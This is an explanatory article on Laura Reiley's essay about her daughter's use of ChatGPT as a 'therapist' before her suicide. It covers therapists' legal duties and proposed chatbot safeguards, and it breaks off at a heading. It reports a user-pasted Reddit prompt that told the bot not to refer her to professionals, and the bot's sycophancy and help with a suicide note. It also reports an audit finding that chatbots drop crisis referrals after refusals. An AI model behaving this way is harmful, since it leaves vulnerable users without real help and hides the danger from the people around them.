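# Laura Reiley's argument that AI therapist chatbots lack human duties to escalate

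## Laura Reiley's essay and the argument it makes

In August 2025 The New York Times published "What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life", an opinion essay by the American journalist Laura Reiley. Her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, had died by suicide that February, aged 29. In her last months Sophie had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, as a therapist. She told it that she planned to kill herself, but kept the plan from the human therapist she was also seeing. Reiley argues that a human therapist who heard the same words would have had to act on them, while the chatbot had no obligation or means to act.

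OpenAI estimated in autumn 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the figure of some 800 million users that Scripps News, a US broadcaster, cites.

Reiley is a science writer at Cornell University, a former business of food reporter at The Washington Post and a 2017 Pulitzer finalist, according to her Ambrook author page, *Laura Reiley*. She told Hepburn in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, an episode of the podcast CrisisTalk, that she was "an utter amateur" on AI and mental health. Her husband, Jonathan Rottenberg, is a psychologist at Cornell who studies depression.

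### The case

Most of what the public knows comes from Reiley's interviews and from the nearly 1,800-page chat log she gave to NPR, the US public radio network, for *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*. The fullest chronology is in *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025), published in the London newspaper The Times. The messages in the log are undated, so parts of the sequence are approximate.

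Sophie worked in health policy in Washington. She left her job in 2024 and spent the summer travelling. When she came back, the job market was slow, and she was anxious and sleeping badly. Around October she copied a prompt from Reddit that told ChatGPT to act as an expert therapist named Harry, keep her confidences and not refer her to outside professionals. Much of the chat log is about mundane things such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy.

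Sophie wrote to Harry that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving, but that she did not want to, because of what it would do to her family. The Times dates the message to early November.

The published accounts quote several of the bot's replies to her disclosures but don't specify which message each reply answered. Tangermann's *Woman Kills Herself After Talking to OpenAI’s AI Therapist* takes one from the essay, in which the bot told her that she did not have to face the pain alone and that her life had worth. In another, which NPR took from the log, the bot praised her courage and then gave her a six-step list. The steps included talking to a therapist, asking a doctor about medication and making a safety plan, which is a short written list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to call. The list also included 988, the number for the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which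 anyone in the country can call or text.

In these replies, the bot did recommend a therapist and a helpline, which partly contradicts the Scripps News report that it appeared to have respected Sophie's instruction not to send her to outside help. Specialists would call this a crisis referral, a message that names a service and leaves the user to make contact. The replies did not alert anyone else.

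Sophie did not tell her human therapist any of this. On 14 December she called her parents and said she had considered taking her life. They drove to get her and brought her home to Ithaca, New York, where over the following weeks she volunteered, took an acting class and cared for the new puppy. Her parents thought she was recovering. She died on 4 February 2025. In July her best friend visited the family, asked to look at Sophie's laptop once more and found the log.

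### The argument in steps

Reiley writes as a mother and a reporter and does not lay her case out formally. Put together from the essay and the interviews that followed it, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Human therapists work under professional codes that place limits on confidentiality.
2. When a patient states a plan to die by suicide, and not only a wish to be dead, those codes oblige the therapist to act.
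3. Sophie stated such a plan to a chatbot that was presenting itself as her therapist.
4. The chatbot was under no obligation to act and had no mechanism for bringing anyone else in.
5. So a step that might have saved her was missing.

Reiley states the first premise almost word for word in her essay. She writes that most human therapists follow "a strict code of ethics that includes mandatory reporting rules" and that confidentiality has limits.

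On the second, Reiley is more careful in the essay than she has been since. She asks whether OpenAI should have programmed ChatGPT to report the danger to someone who could intervene, and says only that a flesh-and-blood Harry "might have encouraged inpatient treatment or had Sophie involuntarily committed". In interviews she drops the "might". A therapist who hears a plan "has to escalate that", she told New Zealand's public broadcaster in RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*. In RTÉ's *Behind the Story*, she told the Irish broadcaster of "some obligation to escalate". She went furthest with Hepburn, saying a therapist is "ethically and in many cases, legally obliged to escalate". The essay's argument requires only that a competent therapist would probably have done something, whether or not the law compels it. A reader who knows only the interviews will think her whole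 case depends on a settled legal duty.

Reiley is writing about a patient who is a danger to herself. Her essay doesn't use the phrase "duty to warn", which usually applies when a patient threatens another person and the therapist must take steps to protect that person. Her closest terms are "mandatory reporting rules" and the limits of confidentiality in the essay, and "escalate" in the interviews. She uses "escalate" for responses ranging from talking to the patient about inpatient care to alerting the authorities. Escalation here means any step that brings another person in after a disclosure of danger.

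Reiley's argument depends heavily on the distinction between suicidal ideation and a plan. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, with or without any intention to act on them, and Reiley accepts that it is common among depressed and anxious people and does not by itself call for an alarm. A plan is a stated intention with a time, a method or both. Speaking to Hepburn, Reiley described a patient who names both a day and a method, but to RNZ and RTÉ she described one who names only a day. Sophie's November message, as quoted in The Times, gives a rough time but no method, and in the same sentence gives a reason for not going through with it. The message counts as a plan under the looser description, but it is considerably less clear-cut than the case Reiley uses to argue that a therapist would have no choice.

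The fourth premise makes two separate claims, that the chatbot has no duty to escalate and that it has no system for doing so. Only a legislature, a court or a professional body could impose the duty, but a company could build the system at any time without being required to. Both claims were true of ChatGPT in late 2024.

The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the numbered steps, that a human therapist would hear the plan. Sophie had a human therapist, who never heard it. Reiley recognizes this, and her essay suggests that Sophie may have held back because a person could have acted on what she said. The argument calls for a listener with both a therapist's obligations and the chatbot's access to what Sophie confided, and she had no such listener.

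### Agreeableness and secrecy

Reiley's second complaint does not depend on therapists having a duty to escalate. She says that the bot was too agreeable to be useful as a therapist, and that it was so easy to talk to that it replaced the people Sophie might otherwise have told.

AI researchers call this kind of agreeableness sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm whatever the user says. Reiley's best example is a message she described to RNZ, in which Sophie listed good things in her life, including a loving family, close friends, money and physical health, and then said she would end her life after Thanksgiving. Reiley says a therapist would have stopped to ask about the contradiction, but the bot did not. She told Scripps News that "beneficial friction" was missing.

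Reiley sometimes claims more than the log supports. She told Hepburn that the AI "corroborated everything" Sophie believed about herself, citing its tendency to answer dark statements with sympathy. But an AI can tell someone that their pain must be hard to bear without agreeing that they deserve it, and the reply quoted in the essay directly contradicts Sophie's low view of herself.

A narrower version of the argument holds up better and has support from outside the family. NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention non-profit and who struggled with suicidal thoughts herself as a young adult. She found that the bot answered Sophie's requests but missed her state of mind. Whiteside said that if she had known a client was suicidal, she would have begun by asking what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day, when the first one came, and what had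 happened just before it. She also noticed that the bot never explored why Sophie would not talk to her therapist. Reiley similarly says that the bot did no risk assessment, the structured questioning clinicians use to judge how likely a person is to attempt suicide. This is a failure of skill, which a chatbot could correct without alerting anyone.

The claim about substitution is harder to judge. Reiley writes that the chatbot helped Sophie build "a black box" that hid the severity of her distress from those around her, and one episode supports this. After Sophie came home, her parents asked her to write down what she would do for herself each day. She returned with a thoughtful list of habits, which they took as a sign that she was thinking clearly. The log later showed that ChatGPT had generated it. "All it did was prevent us from recognising the level of crisis," Reiley told The Times.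 The list deprived her parents of evidence they were relying on without knowing it, though the request was harmless in itself and the chatbot had no intent to deceive.

Reiley has changed her view on whether Sophie would have told a person if she had not had the chatbot. In autumn 2025 she told Scripps News that this was something "we won't and can't know". By the summer of 2026 she told NPR that without the chatbot there would "likely" have been more spillover into Sophie's relationships with real people, "and she might be alive today". None of the published accounts points to new evidence that would explain her added confidence.

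The most direct reply came within days of the essay, from Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in suicide and once hid her own suicidal thoughts from her parents. In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), she calls it unfair to blame ChatGPT for Sophie's secrecy, because people concealed such thoughts long before chatbots existed. She cites a study in which 48% of American adults who had considered suicide said they hid it from a therapist or physician, and a review of research in which, by her weighting, about two-thirds of people who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in the week before. These figures make it quite plausible that Sophie would have told nobody, but they do not rule out the essay's more modest claim that the chatbot made it easier for her to stay silent.

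### What Reiley does not claim

Reiley argues that a product is faulty if millions of vulnerable people use it and it may harm some of them. She does not say that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. "Harry didn't kill Sophie", she writes in the essay, and *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that she still holds that view. She and her husband chose not to sue OpenAI, unlike the parents of Adam Raine, who allege that ChatGPT gave their 16-year-old son harmful advice before he died. She told The Times that chatbots would probably do more good than harm.

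Reiley presents some of the bot's advice as sound. She writes that it urged Sophie to seek professional help, make a safety plan and confide in people she loved. But she objects that this advice was too weak a response to what Sophie had said. Breathing exercises and gratitude journalling are no answer to someone who has named a date for her suicide, and a long list of bullet points is easy to ignore. Reiley finds it indefensible that the bot answered questions about doses of psychiatric drugs as if it were qualified to, and that it eventually wrote a suicide note.

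### What escalation could have changed

The essay concludes that escalation might have saved Sophie. The chronology limits that possibility to the five or six weeks between the early November message and the telephone call of 14 December. During that time her parents knew that she was anxious and unwell, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word depression, but they did not know that she was thinking of suicide. The Times reports that she was living alone, while NPR reports that she moved in with her parents in the autumn, which would have allowed them to watch over her sooner. An alert in those weeks would have told the family something they had no other way of learning, and there is good reason to think they would have acted on it, since in December they got into the car as soon as they heard.

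Escalation would have helped less after 14 December, because the people best placed to help Sophie then knew that she had been in danger. She was living with them, one of them studied depression for a living, and they had doctors looking into her physical symptoms. Their knowledge was not enough to prevent her death just over seven weeks later.

But they did not know everything. Sophie had persuaded them that the December crisis was a passing moment. That probably explains why Reiley told Scripps News that nobody "at any point thought she was at risk of self-harm", which is otherwise hard to reconcile with the December call. An alert in January could still have told them that the danger had not passed. How much it would have added depends on what Sophie was writing to Harry by then, which is hard to establish because the log is undated.

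Freedenthal gives another reason for caution in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). She cites a study which found that roughly 10% of people who die by suicide in the United States had seen a mental health professional within the previous week. With almost 50,000 such deaths in 2023, that comes to about 5,000 people a year. The figure weakens any assumption that a human therapist would have prevented Sophie's death. It is weaker evidence against Reiley's actual argument, because it does not separate patients who told their clinician about a plan from those who, like Sophie, did not.

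## What a therapist must do when a patient states a suicide plan

American therapists owe a suicidal patient a duty of care, which means they must act as a reasonably skilled professional would. If they fall short and the patient dies as a result, the family can sue for negligence. Griffin (2011), a staff attorney at the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, writes that courts generally expect "reasonable" or "appropriate" steps, and that no set of interventions suits every suicidal client. At trial, expert witnesses testify about what a competent therapist would have done in the same circumstances.

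Compulsory and optional steps are hard to separate, because a step that no statute mentions can still be the only defensible one for a particular patient, and a therapist who skipped it could lose a lawsuit. Reiley is right that a therapist who hears a suicide plan has to do something, but whether the therapist has to involve another person depends on the patient and state law.

### From assessment to commitment

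Assessing the risk is the step closest to an outright requirement. Griffin says the law expects a therapist to make reasonable efforts to find out how much danger the patient is in. That means asking directly about suicidal thoughts, earlier attempts, depression and past treatment, and often requesting old records. A therapist does not have to predict correctly, and a suicide does not in itself prove negligence, but a therapist who never asked will find it hard to plead ignorance later. After Sophie's November message, a therapist would have needed to ask how firm the date was, whether she had a method in mind, and how much her fear of hurting her family was holding her back.

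In her essay in The New York Times, Reiley writes that suicidal thoughts like Sophie's typically interrupt a therapy session and lead to a checklist and a safety plan. That is a fair description of good practice. The best-known safety plan is the work of the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown. Clinician and patient fill in six parts together:

1. Warning signs that a crisis may be starting.
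2. Things the patient can do alone to take their mind off it.
3. People and places that offer distraction.
4. Friends or relatives the patient can ask for help.
5. Professionals and crisis services to contact.
6. Ways to make the patient's surroundings safer by keeping dangerous means out of reach.

In a crisis, the patient works down the list until something helps, or goes straight to the professionals if the danger is immediate. According to the essay, ChatGPT suggested some parts of such a plan to Sophie, including a list of emergency contacts and limits on her access to things she might use to harm herself. But it left her to put the plan together alone. A clinician would have gone through it with her and could have asked whether the people she listed knew how she was feeling.

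The main study of the Stanley-Brown plan in adults, published in 2018, took place in the emergency departments of nine US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. At five of them, staff made a safety plan with patients who had come in over a suicide-related concern but did not need to be admitted. Staff then phoned each patient at least twice to check their suicide risk, revise the plan and encourage further treatment. The other four hospitals gave their usual care.

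The researchers used medical records to follow 1,640 patients for six months. Of the 1,186 who received the plan and the calls, 36 (3.03%) engaged in suicidal behaviour, as did 24 of the 454 (5.29%) in the comparison group (odds ratio 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.95). Patients with a plan also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

In absolute terms, about one fewer patient showed suicidal behaviour for every 44 who received the plan and the calls. The researchers compared hospitals rather than assigning patients at random, so other differences between the hospitals could explain part of the gap. (A later review, *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, wrongly calls the study a randomised trial.) Patients received the plan and the telephone calls together, so the study can't show the effect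 of either alone. About 88% of the patients were men, and their average age was in the late forties, so they were not much like Sophie.

Other research in adults has had similar results. The same review gives a pooled relative risk of 0.57 for suicidal behaviour among adults with a safety plan. By contrast, *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) found no measurable benefit from safety planning alone, but it drew on only five studies, with a moderate to high risk of bias.

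No general legal rule requires safety planning, but it is good practice. *Suicide Safety Planning*, a survey of clinicians who use it, notes that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends it as a standard of care for people at risk. A therapist who left it out would find that hard to justify to a jury. The older alternative was a no-suicide contract, in which the patient promises not to attempt suicide. According to *Safety Planning*, a review of care at discharge from psychiatric hospitals, there is no evidence that these contracts work, and patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician.

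The next step is usually to involve family or other clinicians, which is ordinary good practice when the patient agrees. Griffin lists consulting the patient's psychiatrist and bringing a relative or friend into the treatment plan among the normal ways to reduce risk. Sharing information with another clinician can also be a legal duty. Griffin cites *Gross v. Allen*, a 1994 California case in which the court held a psychiatrist liable for not disclosing a patient's high risk of suicide to the colleague who was admitting her to an eating-disorder programme.

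If outpatient care will not keep the patient safe, the therapist can recommend voluntary admission to a hospital, provided the patient agrees and a place is available. If the ideal programme is full or does not exist, the therapist turns to the next best option, such as more frequent sessions and a psychiatrist's help. Involuntary commitment, which means holding someone in a psychiatric hospital against their will because they are dangerous to themselves or others, is the last resort. A therapist can usually start the process, but the decision belongs to doctors and, if the patient objects, to a court.

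### Telling someone without the patient's consent

Sophie told the chatbot that she had not opened up to anyone about her suicidal thoughts and did not plan to, so she would probably have refused to let a therapist call her parents. The hard case for Reiley's premise is therefore a patient who states a plan and wants it kept secret.

Standard 4.05 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to disclose confidential information without consent where the law mandates it, or where the law permits it for a valid purpose, such as protecting the patient from harm. The standard does not require disclosure beyond what the law already requires. Reiley's essay correctly says that in some states psychologists who break the code can face disciplinary or legal consequences, but keeping a suicidal patient's confidence does not by itself break this standard.

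California's confidentiality law is similar. Griffin explains that therapists there may share information with other health professionals for diagnosis or treatment. They may also tell someone who can help, such as a relative or the police, if they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat.

Many clinicians describe the rule more strongly than the code does. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, says that therapists explain at the outset when confidentiality "must be broken", including when there are concerns about suicidal intent. A patient who has heard this explanation, or a parent who has heard about it, could reasonably conclude that a therapist has no choice but to break confidentiality.

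Reiley's phrase "mandatory reporting rules" adds to the confusion, because these laws do not normally cover a competent adult's suicide plan. They require certain professionals to report certain dangers, mostly abuse, to an authority. According to the company Ease Health, mental health professionals must report suspected child abuse in all 50 states and abuse of elderly or dependent adults in most states.

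### Danger to others and danger to oneself

The legal duty people most often think of comes from a murder. According to a lawsuit by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist in 1969 that he was going to kill a woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but let him go when he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months after telling his psychologist.

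In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled that therapists can owe a duty to someone who is not their patient. When a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that can mean warning the victim, notifying the police or taking some other step.

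Most states followed in some form. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit a therapist to disclose a threat without requiring it, and four that recognise no such duty. Counts vary between surveys because researchers classify the statutes differently. These figures cover threats to other people, so they don't show that 29 states oblige therapists to report a suicide plan.

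A lower California court considered that question directly two years after *Tarasoff*. Tammy Bellah, a patient of the Berkeley psychiatrist Daniel Greenson, died by suicide in 1973. Greenson had concluded that she was disposed to suicide and written this in his notes. Her parents, who were spending the academic year in New Jersey, sued him for failing to prevent her death and for failing to warn them.

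In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeals agreed with the parents that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is likely to attempt suicide has a duty to take appropriate preventive measures. It said that a trial, with expert testimony, would have to settle what those measures were. But the court found no duty to tell the parents, because forcing psychiatrists to reveal even specific signs of suicidal tendencies in outpatients "could well inhibit psychiatric treatment". *Tarasoff* had overridden confidentiality to protect the public from violent assault, and the court would not extend that exception to patients who threatened only themselves. Griffin explains the clinical worry behind the ruling, that a forced disclosure can rupture the relationship with the therapist and leave the patient in more danger.

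*Bellah* is not binding outside California. The parents' claim failed anyway because they had sued too late, and the state's supreme court later described the passage on the duty of care as dictum, a remark that did not decide the case. Still, *Bellah* is about as close as a court could come to Reiley's question, since the psychiatrist knew of the danger and the parents did not. The court concluded that he had to respond to the danger but did not have to tell them.

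### New York

Sophie's parents lived in Ithaca, so New York law is the natural choice for testing Reiley's premise. But it may not have governed Sophie's therapist at the time of the message in early November. Chatterjee reports that Sophie had come home by Thanksgiving, some weeks later.

New York has a reporting requirement that covers suicide. Section 9.46 of its Mental Hygiene Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Reports of substantial risk or threat of harm by mental health professionals*, requires clinicians who judge that a current patient is likely to do serious harm to themselves or others to report it to the county's director of community services as soon as practicable. The rule covers psychiatrists, psychologists, clinical social workers and mental health counsellors, among others. Clinicians are immune from liability for reporting or not reporting if they decide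 reasonably and in good faith.

But the report is for a firearms check. If the director agrees with the clinician, he or she sends the patient's name and other identifying details to the state's criminal justice agency, which can use them only to decide whether the patient may have a gun licence or possess a firearm. Monroe County's *Reporting under NYS Mental Hygiene Law 9.46*, which reprints the state's guidance, says that a licensing official must suspend or revoke any licence the patient holds, and that the agency must destroy the information after five years. Nassau County's *Article 9.46* warns clinicians that a report "does not trigger any other action" and tells them to call 911 in an emergency. The report might stop a patient from having a gun, but it would not have told Sophie's parents anything or sent anyone to see her.

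Getting a patient into hospital involves a different procedure. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Mental Hygiene Law Section 9.45* (text as of October 2024), a treating psychologist, nurse or social worker can report a dangerously ill patient to the same county director. The director may then order the patient's removal to a hospital, but doesn't have to. A parent can make the same report. So if Sophie was in New York by November, a therapist who warned her parents then would have put them in a position to report to the director themselves.

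The hospital must apply its own test before admitting the patient. Public.Law's *N.Y. Mental Hygiene Law Section 9.39* allows an emergency admission if the person appears to have a mental illness for which immediate hospital care is appropriate and which is likely to result in serious harm to themselves or others. Suicide threats can meet the harm requirement when they show a substantial risk of physical harm. A staff physician must examine the patient first, and a psychiatric colleague must confirm the finding within 48 hours. The hospital can then hold the patient for up to fifteen days. The patient, a relative or a friend can demand a court hearing, which must normally begin within five days.

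A change that took effect in August 2025, six months after Sophie died, widened the state's test to include people whose illness leaves them unable to meet essential needs such as food and shelter (*Important Changes to New York’s Mental Hygiene Law*, from the law firm Abrams Fensterman, 2025). It would have made little difference to a case that rested on a threat of suicide.

Sophie's message might have met the test, since she had stated a plan. But the planned date was weeks away, she was reluctant to go through with it, and she had no history of mental illness. A doctor who met the composed young woman her parents describe might well have sent her home with a safety plan and an appointment.

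A bill before the New York State Senate (2021) would have created something much closer to the duty Reiley describes. It would have added a section 9.42, requiring practitioners to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk whenever a client directly communicated a threat of serious, imminent harm to themselves or to an identifiable person. There was still no section 9.42 in November 2026, when Public.Law listed 9.41 followed by 9.43.

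### Counsellors without a licence

All these duties belong to licensed professionals. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of Grace Community Church in Los Angeles County, received counselling from its pastors. He died by suicide in 1979, three weeks after an earlier attempt. His parents sued the church and four pastors, arguing that they should have referred him to a mental health professional.

In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), a majority of the Supreme Court of California ruled that "nontherapist counselors" have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to professional care. The majority reasoned that the pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings and no supervised medical relationship with him, and that foreseeing a suicide was not enough to create a duty to prevent it. It also feared that people in need would avoid counsellors if they thought a private disclosure could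 get them committed, and noted that Californian law allows anyone to start commitment proceedings but does not require it.

The case also shows that escalation can fail when the people who are told do not act. A hospital doctor told Nally's parents that their son was suicidal. A psychiatrist and another physician each recommended a psychiatric hospital, but Nally refused to go. The psychiatrist then offered to come to the house and arrange an involuntary commitment, but Nally's parents declined.

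The justices split 5–2 on the pastors' duty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Reject ‘Clergy Malpractice’ Claim in Suicide*. Justice Marcus Kaufman, writing for the two, argued that pastors who claimed to be competent to treat severe depression did owe Nally a duty to recognise their limits and advise him to get medical help, though he thought they had met it. The majority declined to rule out liability for unlicensed counsellors who hold themselves out as professionals.

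A chatbot has no licence either, so it is closer to the pastors than to Greenson. One that answers as an expert therapist might fall into the gap the majority left, although Sophie herself pasted in the prompt that gave ChatGPT its therapist persona. Even Kaufman's version of the duty would require only advice to seek professional help, which ChatGPT gave her.

### Is a therapist "legally obliged to escalate"?

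Reiley's strongest claim, that a therapist is "ethically and in many cases, legally obliged to escalate", goes too far if escalation means telling someone else. A therapist who heard Sophie's plan and carried on with breathing exercises would have risked a negligence suit. But one who assessed her carefully, made a safety plan, saw her twice a week and told no one else might have broken no law, except New York's reporting rule if it applied.

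The claim that a therapist has a legal duty to act is strongest when the danger is so close that no competent therapist would keep it confidential. Failing to call anyone could then be negligence, which a jury would decide after hearing from experts. Sophie's message in November was not clearly such a case, but her situation by January might have been, depending on what she would have told a person who asked. The claim of an ethical duty is easier to defend because clinicians expect one another to act on a stated plan, even though the psychologists' code lets the psychologist decide whether to break confidentiality.

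The essay's more cautious "might have" is much closer to the law, though a hospital would have made the final decision on commitment. A therapist who knew what the chatbot knew would have had to decide whether to call someone, would have been allowed to do so, and could have had to defend the decision in court.

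## Reiley's remedies and what companies and laws now do

Reiley has never published a finished proposal. In her essay she leaves the problem to "smarter minds than mine", and she told Hepburn she did not know the answer. She would like a chatbot to switch into a "secondary mode" when a user states a clear, explicit plan. That mode might do anything from withholding a piece of text to calling the police.

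### Refusing to write a suicide note

NPR, which read the log, reported that ChatGPT refused Sophie's first two requests for a suicide note and complied with the third. In her New York Times essay, Reiley instead writes that Sophie asked Harry "to improve her note" so that it would hurt her parents less. The difference matters for designing safeguards because a rule against writing a note from scratch could miss a request to edit one.

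Reiley never spells out such a rule, but her criticism implies it. The rule is the least intrusive remedy because it doesn't require telling anyone anything. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis services instead, but it does not mention suicide notes.

Making a refusal last is harder. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, report that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, a problem OpenAI has acknowledged. Even if the chatbot keeps refusing, the user can write the note without help. A repeated request for a suicide note is also much stronger evidence of danger than Sophie's November message was, so a chatbot should do more than refuse.

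Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who reviewed the log for NPR, thinks the chatbot should refuse much earlier. She told Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, that a chatbot asked to become a "Harry" should reply that it is a machine, can't act as a therapist, and will help the user work out whom to talk to. In Sophie's case that would have been around October, before she mentioned her plan. Tennessee has since banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The ban applies more easily to a company that markets a robot therapist than to a case where a user pastes in her own persona.

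### A safety plan before the chat continues

ChatGPT suggested a safety plan to Sophie. In her essay, Reiley asks whether a company could "force a user to complete a mandatory safety plan" before giving any more advice or "therapy". Saltz and Leibowicz list the measures six large developers were taking in early 2026, and their list includes no compulsory plan. To build one, a company would have to settle three questions that Reiley leaves open.

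Reiley told Hepburn that an explicit plan should trigger escalation. This threshold would not apply to the many users who have suicidal thoughts but no plan. Sophie's message, which gave a rough date but no method, is a borderline case.

Software can check that every box in a safety plan is filled in, but not whether the friend listed in the fourth box would answer the phone. Sophie could have had ChatGPT fill in the boxes, as it did with the list of habits she gave her parents. The evidence for safety plans comes from clinicians who wrote them with patients and telephoned afterwards. We can infer little from it about a form that someone completes alone to get back to a conversation.

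If the user refuses, Reiley's wording implies that the chat stops. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that stopping is the wrong response, and that chatbots offering only a stock referral put protecting their developers from liability ahead of helping users who may have nobody else to talk to. A teenager admitting to distress for the first time may take the stock referral as a rejection and not try again.

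They propose that chatbots behave like the teachers and religious leaders who train as "community helpers". The chatbot would ask directly about risk, keep talking before and during a referral, and offer a safety plan "when users are open to it". It would still recommend emergency care to a user who pushed back. They base this proposal on principles and user surveys, not a trial. Several of the authors work for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot and could benefit from the liability protection they suggest for developers who follow approved guidelines.

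No study has tested a compulsory plan in a chatbot, but there is now good evidence on what chatbots do when a user declines help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. The simulated user began by expressing a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. It declined each referral with a stock line until the chatbot stopped recommending outside help or it had declined ten times, then changed the subject to medieval history.

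The chatbots made a referral in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply, but they differed widely in how long they persisted when the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, almost always stopping at the first refusal. Eight chatbots gave up after a single refusal at least half the time. Chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when the user expressed an intention to act than when the user expressed a wish to be dead. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner.

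| Chatbot | Conversations still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies urging outside help | Replies asking about safety | Replies asking what stood in the way of getting help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.6% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 43.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

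The last three columns, which cover replies to refusals, show why persistence alone is a poor measure of quality. Gemini kept repeating the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude asked every time but stopped referring the user to anyone else, though Claude Opus 5.5 returned to the referral after the change of subject in 76% of conversations. The chatbots that stopped making the referral soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support.

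Whiteside complained that the bot in Sophie's log never explored why she would not talk to her therapist. The audit suggests this hasn't changed much. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2%) asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

The scripted user never softened or explained a refusal, though a real person might. The researchers also accessed the models directly, without the instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so ChatGPT as people use it could do better or worse.

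### Bringing a person into the conversation

Reiley asked in the Hepburn interview whether a "human emergency care person" could come on the line. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a human trained in assessing suicide risk. She would like AI companies to work with services such as 988, and suggested "having a human jump into the conversation". Whiteside proposes a gentler version in which the chatbot offers to connect the user to 988 and suggests ways to lower their stress during the call. She wants AI companies to help pay for the counsellors.

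"Warm handoff" is clinicians' term for a direct introduction from one provider to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. They leave open whether a chatbot can make one.

Existing measures fall short of that. When Hepburn tested ChatGPT in March 2026, it displayed a box with links to call, text or start a live chat with 988. The box saves the user some effort, but it is still a crisis referral because nothing happens until the user clicks. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that brought a person in directly over self-harm.

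China's draft rules would have required a human to take over the conversation whenever a user clearly raised self-harm, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It cites a warning from the scholar Jeremy Daum that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make matters worse. The final rules, as summarised in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), require the provider to "intervene", with no mention of a human takeover.

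Staffing is the other obstacle. Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, so handing each of them over to a person once would mean more than 170,000 handovers a day. A company could limit handovers to users who state a plan, but it would then depend on software to distinguish plans from suicidal thoughts.

### Telling someone the user has chosen

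Reiley's essay asks whether Harry should have reported the danger "to someone who could have intervened". OpenAI has since built part of a system for doing that. It began rolling out Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults, in May 2026. OpenAI describes these steps:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept. Until they do, the feature is off.
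3. If automated monitoring picks up talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests how to begin.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, with a target of under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text message or in-app notification. It gives the general reason, asks them to check in and links to guidance on difficult conversations. It contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

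Either party can end the arrangement at any time.

Wilcox called this "a small step in the right direction". She told NPR that a user can open another account with no contact attached, and that if the chosen person declines the invitation, the strain could leave the user worse off. Her main objection is that the feature puts the responsibility back on the person in danger. The head of the American Psychological Association, which advised on the design, praises it for preserving the user's choice. Both are describing a feature that leaves the decision to the user, so it is weakest for people like Sophie who are determined that nobody should know. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no figures.

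The safeguard is stronger for teenagers. If a parent has linked a teenager's account to their own, OpenAI can alert the parent to signs of acute distress, whereas adult users have to arrange such a warning themselves.

### Alerting the authorities

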